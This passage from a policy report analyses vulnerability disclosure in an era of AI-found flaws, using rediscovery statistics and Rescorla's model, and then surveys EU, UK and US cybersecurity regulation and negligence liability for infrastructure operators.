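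Outsiders can't tell how well the board chooses. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how dangerous the other 9% were or how long it had used the 91% first. According to the first official count, which became public in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these had already been through the process in an earlier year, so the government had apparently kept them for a time. The number of flaws the government still keeps is secret.

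Someone can also steal a secret flaw. The NSA reportedly kept the flaw later exploited by WannaCry and NotPetya for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Any large store of unpatched flaws carries this risk, including the thousands that AI companies now hold while they wait for reviewers and maintainers.

Since 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, which gives officials an early look at flaws that other people found.

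### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Most people who report flaws assume that each one they remove leaves fewer for attackers. Rescorla doubted this. He compared a researcher who tells the maker with one who stays silent. If she tells the maker, the patch and the public notice come out together, and attackers break into machines whose owners are slow to patch. Call the damage from these attacks A. If she stays silent, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case the attacker does some extra damage in secret, S, until somebody notices, and then the public damage A follows anyway. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected damage only when

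p × (A + S) > A

p has to be above 91% if secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, and above 50% if they do equal damage.

Rescorla estimated p, the chance that anyone finds a particular flaw again, from the rate at which people were finding flaws. He assumed that they find the remaining flaws in random order, so discoveries slow down as the supply shrinks, and the slowdown can be used to estimate how many flaws are left. If there is no slowdown, the supply is practically unlimited and p is tiny. He found no convincing slowdown in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, and concluded that there was no reason to believe disclosure reduced the total damage.

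Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied in 2006 with better data on OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made removing flaws a priority, so a slowdown in discoveries was most likely to appear there. They dated 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and found that 87 had already been in the code when the period began. People found these older flaws less and less often, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. However, the median flaw took at least 2.6 years to be found. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and still found that OpenBSD became more secure with age.

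Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched, which matters more now than it did in 2006. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was 27 years old, so it was in the code for most of the period they studied, yet no human reviewer had reported it. Only the supply of flaws that people could find with the tools of the time had been shrinking.

Silvanovich likewise writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Rescorla's model can't explain this acceleration because it has no term for better tools. Nobody knows how long the supply of new flaws will last. OpenBSD gives some reason to expect that it will shrink again if maintainers fix what the models find, but an even better model could then find more.

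### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's weakest assumption was that flaws are found in random order, and he acknowledged in the paper that it counted against disclosure. If everyone tends to find the same flaws first, a researcher who stays silent can expect someone else to find the same flaw soon. Thor Lancelot Simon raised this objection on a mailing list in June 2004, saying that in his experience people often found the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

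In 2017, researchers at RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such flaws a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 published flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phones, and estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

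Much of the difference comes from the samples. People who collect exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while thousands of researchers examine browsers because browser makers pay rewards for flaws. Neither sample could include people who found a flaw and told nobody, so the true rates are probably higher.

If p is the chance that someone else finds the flaw within one year, the chance that nobody else finds it within t years is (1 − p)^t, and the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^t. For a 90-day delay, t is 90/365, or about 0.25.

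| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 20% (upper estimate of Herr and colleagues) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 89% |
| 50% (assumed) | 5.5% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 90% (assumed) | 17% | 43% | Almost 100% |

At RAND's rate, very few flaws become known to somebody else before a 90-day deadline. At a rate of 50%, about one in six does, and a 30-day deadline cuts this to about one in 18. Whether the shorter deadlines make sense therefore depends heavily on which rate in the table is closest to the truth for flaws that AI models find.

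The formula assumes that rediscovery is equally likely throughout the year after a flaw is first found, which is doubtful. In the Android data, about 20% of the flaws had a second finder within 90 days and only slightly more within 120. Rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the first discovery, perhaps because several people are trying the same new technique. If they do cluster, the table understates the risk of short delays. The clustering may be stronger with AI, because thousands of people start using a new model in the same week.

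### Whether similar models find the same flaws

Several people who handle vulnerability reports believe that independent groups using language models find the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote in April that his team was getting reports of the same flaw from several such groups while the flaw was still supposed to be secret. In the same discussion, another developer argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

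The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports further cases from security researcher Himanshu Anand. In April he reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get items for free, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A week after a serious Linux flaw became public, another researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a related one secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch.

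Models from competing companies also find some of the same flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified the faulty code behind four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a small network program built into many routers. At least two of the four also appear on Anthropic's dashboard of flaws that its own models found.

These are anecdotes, and people notice a coincidence more readily than its absence. Anthropic writes that it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. The more than 1,600 duplicates in its ledger are entries that match another of Anthropic's own findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so they do not show that outsiders are finding the same flaws.

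The best evidence against overlap is Palo Alto Networks' trial, in which different models found mostly different flaws. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, which shows that one company's models often find the same bug again. The two findings are consistent, since similar models probably find many of the same flaws and models from different companies fewer.

The chance of rediscovery also depends on how much an attacker spends. Anthropic's agents made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, and one of them found the 27-year-old flaw. The formula works for attempts as well as for years. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, an attacker who pays for 100 attempts with the same model finds the flaw about 10% of the time, and one who pays for 1,000 finds it about 63% of the time. One success is a poor basis for estimating the odds, but it suggests that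 even an attacker with the same model might not find the flaw. An obvious mistake in popular software may have ten finders in a month, while a subtle one stays hidden from anyone who doesn't spend thousands of dollars on that program.

All this evidence comes from software that many people are examining. There seem to be no rediscovery figures for industrial controllers, whose code is harder to get. Flaws in controllers are probably rediscovered less often for now, but that could change quickly if attackers took an interest.

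### What a patch teaches attackers

Releasing a patch reveals something about the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed, and the change usually points to the mistake. Anand did this for the web framework React with the help of a language model and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. The agents in the PaperCut campaign used the same method. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no delay between patch and exploit.

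Open-source projects have an additional problem because they develop in public. A fix can be visible in a project's code weeks or months before anyone announces it or sends it to users. A vague description of the change used to give some protection because few people had time to read every change, but an AI agent can read them all.

In Rescorla's formula, faster attacks after a patch increase A, the damage from public attacks, which by itself favors silence. If secret attacks initially do a tenth of the damage of public ones, doubling A raises the value of p, the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, above which disclosure does less harm than silence from 91% to 95%. But AI also raises p. Once an attacker is practically certain to find the flaw, disclosure is better however large A becomes, because the public damage will happen anyway and silence only adds the secret damage. The argument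 for reporting flaws is therefore strongest for obvious ones in popular software, and considerably weaker for subtle ones in products that few people examine.

The formula also treats A as fixed, although owners can reduce it. If more of them patch in the first days or block outside access, fewer attacks succeed after publication.

### Products that will get no patch

The usual reasoning about disclosure fails in several ways for legacy products. A deadline can't hurry a maker that has closed or dropped the product. Finding a flaw doesn't reduce the supply of exploitable flaws either, because the flaw stays in every device. In Rescorla's model, the number of vulnerable machines falls after publication as owners patch, but owners of a legacy product can only replace or shield their devices, which may take many years.

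Project Zero's rule makes almost no allowance for this. Silvanovich advises makers to prepare defences that don't need a patch, and says exceptions like those made for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware, will remain rare. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to refer a flaw to an outside coordinator if the maker doesn't answer within 15 days, and then publishes when the normal period ends. The company reserves the right to adjust deadlines when a repair is exceptionally complex, but the policy doesn't address products that will never be repaired.

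If finders keep quiet about such flaws, operators can't shield the affected equipment. A town that knows its PLC has a serious flaw can put it behind a gateway in a week, and a manager who can point to a named flaw has a better chance of getting funding. Secrecy is also unlikely to last as long as the equipment. Even at RAND's low rediscovery rate, there is a 44% chance that someone else finds the flaw within ten years, and a PLC often runs for longer than that.

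Finders can publish the model number, the severity of the flaw and advice to block outside access, while withholding how the flaw works. Project Zero does something similar in its early announcements for products that will get a patch. Attackers still learn from the warning which product is worth many attempts with an AI model. But for devices that owners can take off the internet, the warning probably does more good than harm.

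Another option is a private warning, which OpenAI's policy allows the company to give to CISA or a national emergency team. The agency can pass the warning on if it knows who owns the device, but it can hardly warn a utility about a controller that a contractor connected without telling anyone, so private warnings tend to miss the worst-maintained plants.

The dispute over disclosure hardly matters for exposed equipment that accepts ordinary commands from anyone, such as the Siemens S7-300. Keeping vulnerabilities in such devices secret protects almost nobody, because an attacker can control the devices without exploiting one.

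### Who gets the strongest models

The same argument about secrecy applies to the models that find the flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations to give defenders a head start. In June 2026 it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

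Critics first objected to Anthropic's initial requirement that the partners keep their discoveries confidential. According to Quartz (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in a letter that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk. In May Anthropic allowed partners to share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* links the change to criticism that the restrictions left smaller organisations exposed.

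The choice of partners has been harder to settle. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power and water. Anthropic estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it will always put a small town's water plant last.

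Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* complains that specialists in industrial equipment are missing. Finding a flaw in a PLC can require the physical device and knowledge of the process it controls, and the usual fix, a patch, may be unavailable. Nozomi sells security for industrial networks and offers its services in the same article, but its point about hardware is still a good one. A Forescout team destroyed a controller while adapting an exploit, which seems to support the point.

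A small utility may not need Mythos to search for unknown flaws in its PLCs. It couldn't repair the manufacturer's code, so it would gain more if the manufacturer had access. A weaker public model might be good enough to find forgotten modems and factory passwords on the utility's own network. Anthropic also has a programme that lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on defensive work, but a town's only IT employee has to know about it and find time to use it.

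The value of a head start depends on how fast patches reach the equipment. At the water plant with two outages a year, writing, testing and installing a patch takes 135 days on average, so a six-month head start leaves about 47 days to find, confirm and report the flaw. With one outage a year, patching takes about 227 days on average, which is longer than the head start. A cloud company that updates its servers within days can use nearly all of the six months to find and report flaws.

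Open models were only about seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's simulated company network, so restricting access to closed models can give defenders only months to prepare. That time is very useful to browser makers and cloud companies, but much less useful to the owners of old controllers unless they use it to disconnect the controllers.

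## Security rules for manufacturers and infrastructure operators

Laws can require manufacturers to repair flaws and operators, such as towns, to disconnect exposed modems, whereas disclosing a flaw obliges neither to act. The European Union has begun to regulate manufacturers directly, while most other rules apply to the operators of power grids, water systems and government computers.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

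The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers nearly everything sold in the EU that contains software and can connect to another device, including PLCs. The first duties began on 11 September 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) confirms they are in force. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It must also tell the affected users.

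The main duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must ship products with secure default settings, and must repair flaws "without delay" for as long as they support the product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule on default settings should gradually get rid of factory passwords like those in Aliquippa and at the Polish wind farms.

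The support period has to match how long buyers can reasonably expect to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the product's life is shorter. The Act's preamble notes that industrial control systems often run for much longer. Since NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, a manufacturer would have trouble defending a five-year support period for a PLC. But the manufacturer sets the period, and correcting one that is too short depends on a regulator noticing it. A controller that is supported for ten years but used for 15 will still be a legacy system for its last five.

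The Act does much less for equipment already in use. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so a PLC sold the day before that date could still be running, and still be exempt, in 2042. The reporting duties do apply to these older products. If attackers exploit a flaw in a PLC from 2014, the manufacturer has to report it within 24 hours and warn the users, but doesn't have to fix it. The warning is still useful because an owner can put the controller behind a gateway. If the manufacturer has closed, nobody has to send a warning.

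American utilities should benefit too, because Rockwell, Siemens and Schneider Electric sell in both markets and have little reason to withhold a patch they wrote for Europe from customers elsewhere.

### Operators in the EU and Britain

The EU's NIS2 directive covers operators in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, drinking water and public administration. Operators must manage their security risks, check their suppliers and use multi-factor logins where appropriate. They must report serious incidents within 24 hours and give more detail within 72 hours. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2% of turnover.

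EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to pass their own laws implementing NIS2. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27, including Poland, that they had not fully done so. Poland still had no such law when attackers struck its energy sites that December. The wind farms allowed logins without a second factor, the kind of weakness NIS2 is meant to remove. Even if Poland had passed its law on time, it might not have covered some of the farms, because the directive mostly exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and a small turnover.

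Britain still relies on regulations from 2018 for energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The government told the House of Lords in July 2026 that these regulations had "fallen out of date", according to Westminster Brief. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. As introduced, the Bill would also raise the maximum fine from £17 million to 4% of worldwide turnover where that is higher.

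The bill reached the Lords in June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and was still not law in mid-November. The government has kept adding to it. In August it floated a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026). In October it promised to consider how operators should report AI incidents and near misses. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the promise contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, but her complaint about the timetable still seems fair because further legislation and consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to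 enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

As introduced, the bill left out central government departments, so it would not have applied to the Department for Work and Pensions, whose online services attackers disrupted in November.

On 3 December the government also announced that it would ban hospitals, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Jen Ellis, a security consultant, thinks a ban might push organisations to prepare better but doubts that it would stop ransomware attacks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. A ban would not deter attackers like those in Poland, who never asked for money.

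### The American power grid

The US has had binding security rules for its main power grid since the late 2000s. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and a federal regulator approves them. Auditors visit the companies, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy.

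The patching rule suits old equipment better than a simple deadline would. For medium- and high-impact systems, a company has 35 days to decide whether a new patch applies, and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. If the town's water plant had to follow this rule, it usually couldn't install a patch within the 70 days, because testing the patch and waiting for an outage takes 121 days on average. The plant could still comply by putting the PLC behind a gateway and planning the patch for the next outage.

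NERC's security standards set no patching deadline for systems rated low impact, and they don't cover most of the local lines that carry electricity to homes.

### The water rule of 2023

American water utilities have nothing comparable. A 2018 law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, every five years. They certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the assessment, but they don't submit it.

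In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further by telling states to include cybersecurity in their sanitary surveys, the inspections of water systems that they already conduct, usually every three years. The instruction applied wherever a utility uses operational technology. The EPA reasoned that an inspection of a plant's equipment must include the computers that run it, so it issued the instruction as a new interpretation of existing rules, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires.

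Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, and two water utility associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had made a new rule without following the procedure and had exceeded its powers. They also said that sanitary inspectors were not trained to judge computer security and that customers would end up paying. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided whether the requirement was lawful.

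About six weeks later, attackers took over a controller in Aliquippa that was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. An inspector with a one-page checklist could have caught both problems. But with inspections only every three years, Aliquippa probably wouldn't have had one by then, so the withdrawal probably didn't cause that incident. The withdrawal matters more for July 2026, when attackers found more than 100 water systems with exposed equipment, because three years of inspections could have reached nearly every system by then.

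The utility associations supported some regulation. They proposed a body modelled on NERC, in which water engineers would write the standards and the EPA would approve them. In 2024, members of Congress introduced a bill to create such a body.

### Reporting attacks to CISA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Once CISA issues a final rule, the law will require covered organisations to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 10 November. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective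 date.

Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so the utilities hit in July had no such duty. Minnesota has required its public agencies, including cities, to report attacks to the state since December 2024, which may be one reason the wave became visible there first.

CISA estimated that its proposed reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Most small businesses would be exempt, but water systems that serve more than 3,300 people would be covered. If an organisation did not report, CISA could demand information, then issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it. The law exempts state and local governments from these powers, so CISA could not compel reports from the many American water utilities that cities and counties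 own.

Companies complain that they already report the same incidents to other regulators. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

### Federal patching deadlines

CISA can issue binding directives to about 100 federal civilian agencies. From November 2021, these agencies generally had two weeks to fix a flaw after CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced that system on 10 June 2026, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack.

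Agencies must now consider whether outsiders can reach the device, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. Deadlines for fixing a flaw range from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and the least risky flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. They have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these timelines.

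Accounts differ on what triggers the three-day limit. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), says it applies when a flaw meets all four criteria. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that three are enough, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Butera is probably right, since his agency wrote the directive.

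Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. Butera replies that CISA chose three days instead of one because agencies can manage it, and that only 1% of the flaws in their systems needed fixing that quickly, while more than 60% could wait for the next update. If the 1% figure is correct, the directive mostly identifies work that agencies can safely postpone, which may help overworked staff more than another deadline would.

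The directive gives an agency more time to patch a device if the agency takes it off the internet. This is the one measure that the town's water plant could also take within days.

A separate directive from February 2026 requires agencies to list and remove internet-facing devices their makers no longer support, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). No American rule requires this of water utilities in general.

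| Rule | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting in force; main duties from December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large operators | €10 million or 2% of turnover | In force through national laws, many of them late |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators and some of their suppliers | £17 million or 4% of turnover, as introduced | Before Parliament at last report |
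| NERC CIP | Companies on the main US grid | Over $1 million per violation per day | In force |
| US water requirement of 2023 | States and water systems | – | Withdrawn |
| CIRCIA | About 316,000 US organisations, as proposed | Subpoena, then court action | Under White House review at last report |
| CISA directive 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | None | Timelines apply by 7 December 2026 |

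### Presidential orders and British advice

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), eight days before CISA's June directive. The order directed CISA to speed up the defence of federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most advanced AI models where appropriate. It also created a voluntary clearinghouse for AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. It gives utilities no new duties and rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

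On 26 November the White House presented a plan to modernise federal systems. It includes the first update in more than 35 years to the security standards for military and intelligence systems, according to SANA's *البيت الأبيض يطلق خطة لتعزيز الأمن السيبراني* (2026). The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a 2 December statement which said the government was bringing AI developers and infrastructure companies together to strengthen their systems, but that AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement was much calmer than the warning five federal agencies gave in August about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers.

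Britain's NCSC has set the most demanding response time, though only as advice. After two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and to deal with vulnerabilities in the systems that remain connected "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under the advice, legacy systems that an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor should go offline.

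Haigh's advice to patch within hours makes more sense alongside the rest of the list, which recommends fast patching for modern systems and taking old ones off the network. Few plants could install a patch that quickly, and an operator who did so without testing might do more damage than an attacker. Unlike a pump controller, a legacy computer that pays out pensions can't do its job without a connection, so for its owner the advice amounts to replacing it.

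Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new advice. In his view, only the urgency has changed.

### CISA's capacity

CISA is supposed to run the catalogue of exploited flaws, scan for exposed equipment, help agencies meet its directives, warn utilities and, from 2027, read incident reports from up to 316,000 organisations. It expected more than 200,000 such reports by 2033. CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025. Jeffrey Martin of the security company Xint wrote in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network that the agency had since lost a third of them and faced a proposed budget cut of $500 million.

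In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding a service that gave state and local governments free threat warnings, and the non-profit that runs it began charging membership fees. Large cities can pay the fees, so the loss falls mainly on small towns, which had the fewest other sources of help.

A 2015 law protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about attacks, but it is due to expire this December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force discussed how to persuade infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

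### What compliance figures show

The best sign that deadlines work comes from CISA's catalogue, which is public but binding only on federal agencies. In 2024 the security ratings company Bitsight found that these agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline. Agencies may also have better staff than the average company, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. This is still one of the fairest comparisons in the field, because both groups faced the same flaws and had the same patches.

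CISA's directive on cloud security did much worse. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the required settings by the June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not in February 2026. The inspector general concluded that compliance "had not improved", but by his own count the number of fully compliant agencies rose from 14 to 24, a slow improvement. The measure is also strict, since an agency missing a single setting counts as a failure.

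Federal agencies must by law follow CISA's directives, but CISA can't punish those that don't. CISA trained 1,000 people, sent warnings and reported noncompliant agencies to the White House budget office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026). Most federal agencies were still not complying eight months after the deadline, so small utilities can hardly be expected to do better without such help.

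Many agencies don't know what devices they own. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined whether 22 agencies had completed a list of their connected and OT devices, which was due by September 2024. Three had a list that December, and 15 did two years after the deadline. Only seven met all the requirements. When the housing department installed a new inventory system, it found more than 160 devices that the old one had missed. NASA officials said one reason for the delays was that tools that find devices by sending them messages can disrupt sensitive equipment.

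Security rules seem to do very little when nobody checks compliance. In 2024, the EPA found that more than 70% of the water utilities it inspected under the 2018 law were violating basic requirements, and some had never changed their default passwords. In Britain, a 2022 government review found that just over half of regulated operators had updated or strengthened their policies since the 2018 regulations. The operators reported this themselves, and stronger policies don't necessarily make equipment safer.

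Comparisons between sectors are harder to interpret. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone says the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, according to ITPro. The lockouts of July 2026 hit the American water sector, which has almost no binding rules, unlike the power grid. But grid companies also tend to be bigger and richer than water utilities, and would probably be better protected even without the rules.

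The 2018 water law allows a cleaner comparison because it covers only utilities that serve more than 3,300 people. Researchers could count exposed controllers at utilities just above and just below that threshold, which should be alike in most other respects. Nobody seems to have tried this, and no study seems to have measured how many attacks any of these rules prevented.

### Small utilities and the limits of scope

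Critics of the water rule complained about its cost, among other things, which is a reasonable objection for a utility with a single IT employee. The cost of reporting alone looks modest. CISA estimated that its CIRCIA proposal would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $4,400 per covered organisation. Replacing old controllers costs far more. The changes that would have stopped the July attacks are cheap by comparison, but the town then has to pay every week for extra drives to distant pumps.

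Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small operators. NIS2 leaves out most companies with fewer than 50 employees, the American water law applies only to utilities with at least 3,300 customers, CIRCIA would exempt most small businesses, and NERC requires little of low-impact sites. Each threshold is sensible on its own because an attack on one small operator harms few people. But together they leave the sites with the easiest weaknesses unregulated, and attackers have learned to hit dozens of small sites at once. If AI makes small targets easier to attack, as the agencies fear, an operator's size will become a worse guide to the risk of leaving it exempt.

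Regulating suppliers avoids part of this problem. When one manufacturer stops using factory passwords, it protects thousands of utilities without any of them having to hire anyone. The same is true of contractors who install modems. The British bill would let regulators designate important suppliers, but a local contractor with 20 customers might be too obscure to designate.

### Paperwork and safety

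Martin argues that current audits check whether a company has security controls but not whether an attacker can exploit its code. He wants manufacturers of critical software to prove it is safe before selling it, as medical device makers do. His company's business is finding vulnerabilities, so it would profit from such a rule. But the history of the grid standards gives his argument some support. Companies at first decided for themselves which of their assets were critical, and in 2009 only 29% of power generators reported having any. NERC later replaced their judgement with fixed criteria. CISA also requires agencies to look for signs of a break-in and scans their networks itself, which tests the systems rather than the documentation.

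Engineers also worry that a deadline will force them to install a patch that stops a process or disables a safety function. The US pipeline rules show how a regulator can respond. In July 2021, after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to take specific measures, many borrowed from office IT, on fixed schedules. Operators protested that some of these measures would endanger their operations. A year later the agency rewrote the order to require results, such as a control system that keeps running when the office network is compromised, and let each company propose how to achieve them.

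NERC's alternative to patching follows the same reasoning. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where they can, which gives plants less to test. However, flexible rules take more work to enforce. An inspector needs little expertise to check whether a patch is 35 days late, but must understand both gateways and PLCs to judge whether a gateway protects an unpatched PLC. The states that sued in 2023 said they didn't have inspectors with that knowledge.

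## Lawsuits and liability after security failures

The threat of a lawsuit could push a manufacturer or a utility to fix its equipment even where no inspector visits. If a PLC maker saves money by giving every controller the same password, most of the losses fall on towns and their residents, so the maker has little financial reason to stop. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, would give it a reason without anyone having to write a technical standard.

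In the US, most claims over security failures are for negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that courts compensate. Claims after cyberattacks on infrastructure have tended to fail on duty or harm, before any court examined how good the security was.

### The price of reasonable care

A company can be negligent even when it follows common practice in its industry. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather reports that had sent other tugs into harbour. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new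 and available devices". By the same reasoning, a utility can't excuse leaving a default password in place by showing that other utilities do the same.

In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Hand put the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

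Suppose the town's water plant could guard and monitor all its remote connections for $150,000 a year, and that a successful attack would cause $20 million of harm.

| Situation | B | P per year | P × L | Negligent without the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | $150,000 | 0.5% | $100,000 | No |
| Attacks become more likely | $150,000 | 2% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Attacks stay rare, precaution gets cheaper | $50,000 | 0.5% | $100,000 | Yes |

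At the original price, the plant becomes negligent once P passes 0.75%. The table assumes that the precaution would stop every attack. If it stopped only half of them, the plant should compare B with half of P × L. When P is 2%, that is $200,000, which still justifies the expense. Courts seldom have numbers this good, and juries are usually told only that the defendant should have acted as a reasonable person would.

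Cheap AI attacks probably raise P, but nobody has measured by how much. If attackers targeted as many American water systems every month as CISA counted in July 2026, the average system would have about a 0.8% chance of being targeted each year, and a system with an exposed controller would have a much higher chance. The attacks CISA counted aren't known to have involved AI, and most of them probably cost far less than $20 million.

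Pacifici (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, relays an Axios report that more than 100 companies warned in August that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A utility manager who is sued over such an attack in 2027 will have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it.

AI also lowers the cost of precautions (B), mainly by reducing the cost of finding weaknesses. The town still has to pay for sorting the findings, repairs and staff time. Changing a factory password cost close to nothing even before AI, so leaving one on an exposed pump controller fails Hand's test at almost any probability of harm (P).

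### Obstacles in American courts

A town that buys control software accepts a licence that typically disclaims any promise that the software works and limits damages to the purchase price. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. In 2000 Washington State's supreme court held that a construction company whose bidding software had produced a bid $1.95 million too low could recover only what it had paid for the software.

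People who never signed a licence face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. If they sue for negligence, they can generally recover for injuries and damaged property, but not for purely financial losses. The rule exists to stop one mistake from producing an unlimited number of claims.

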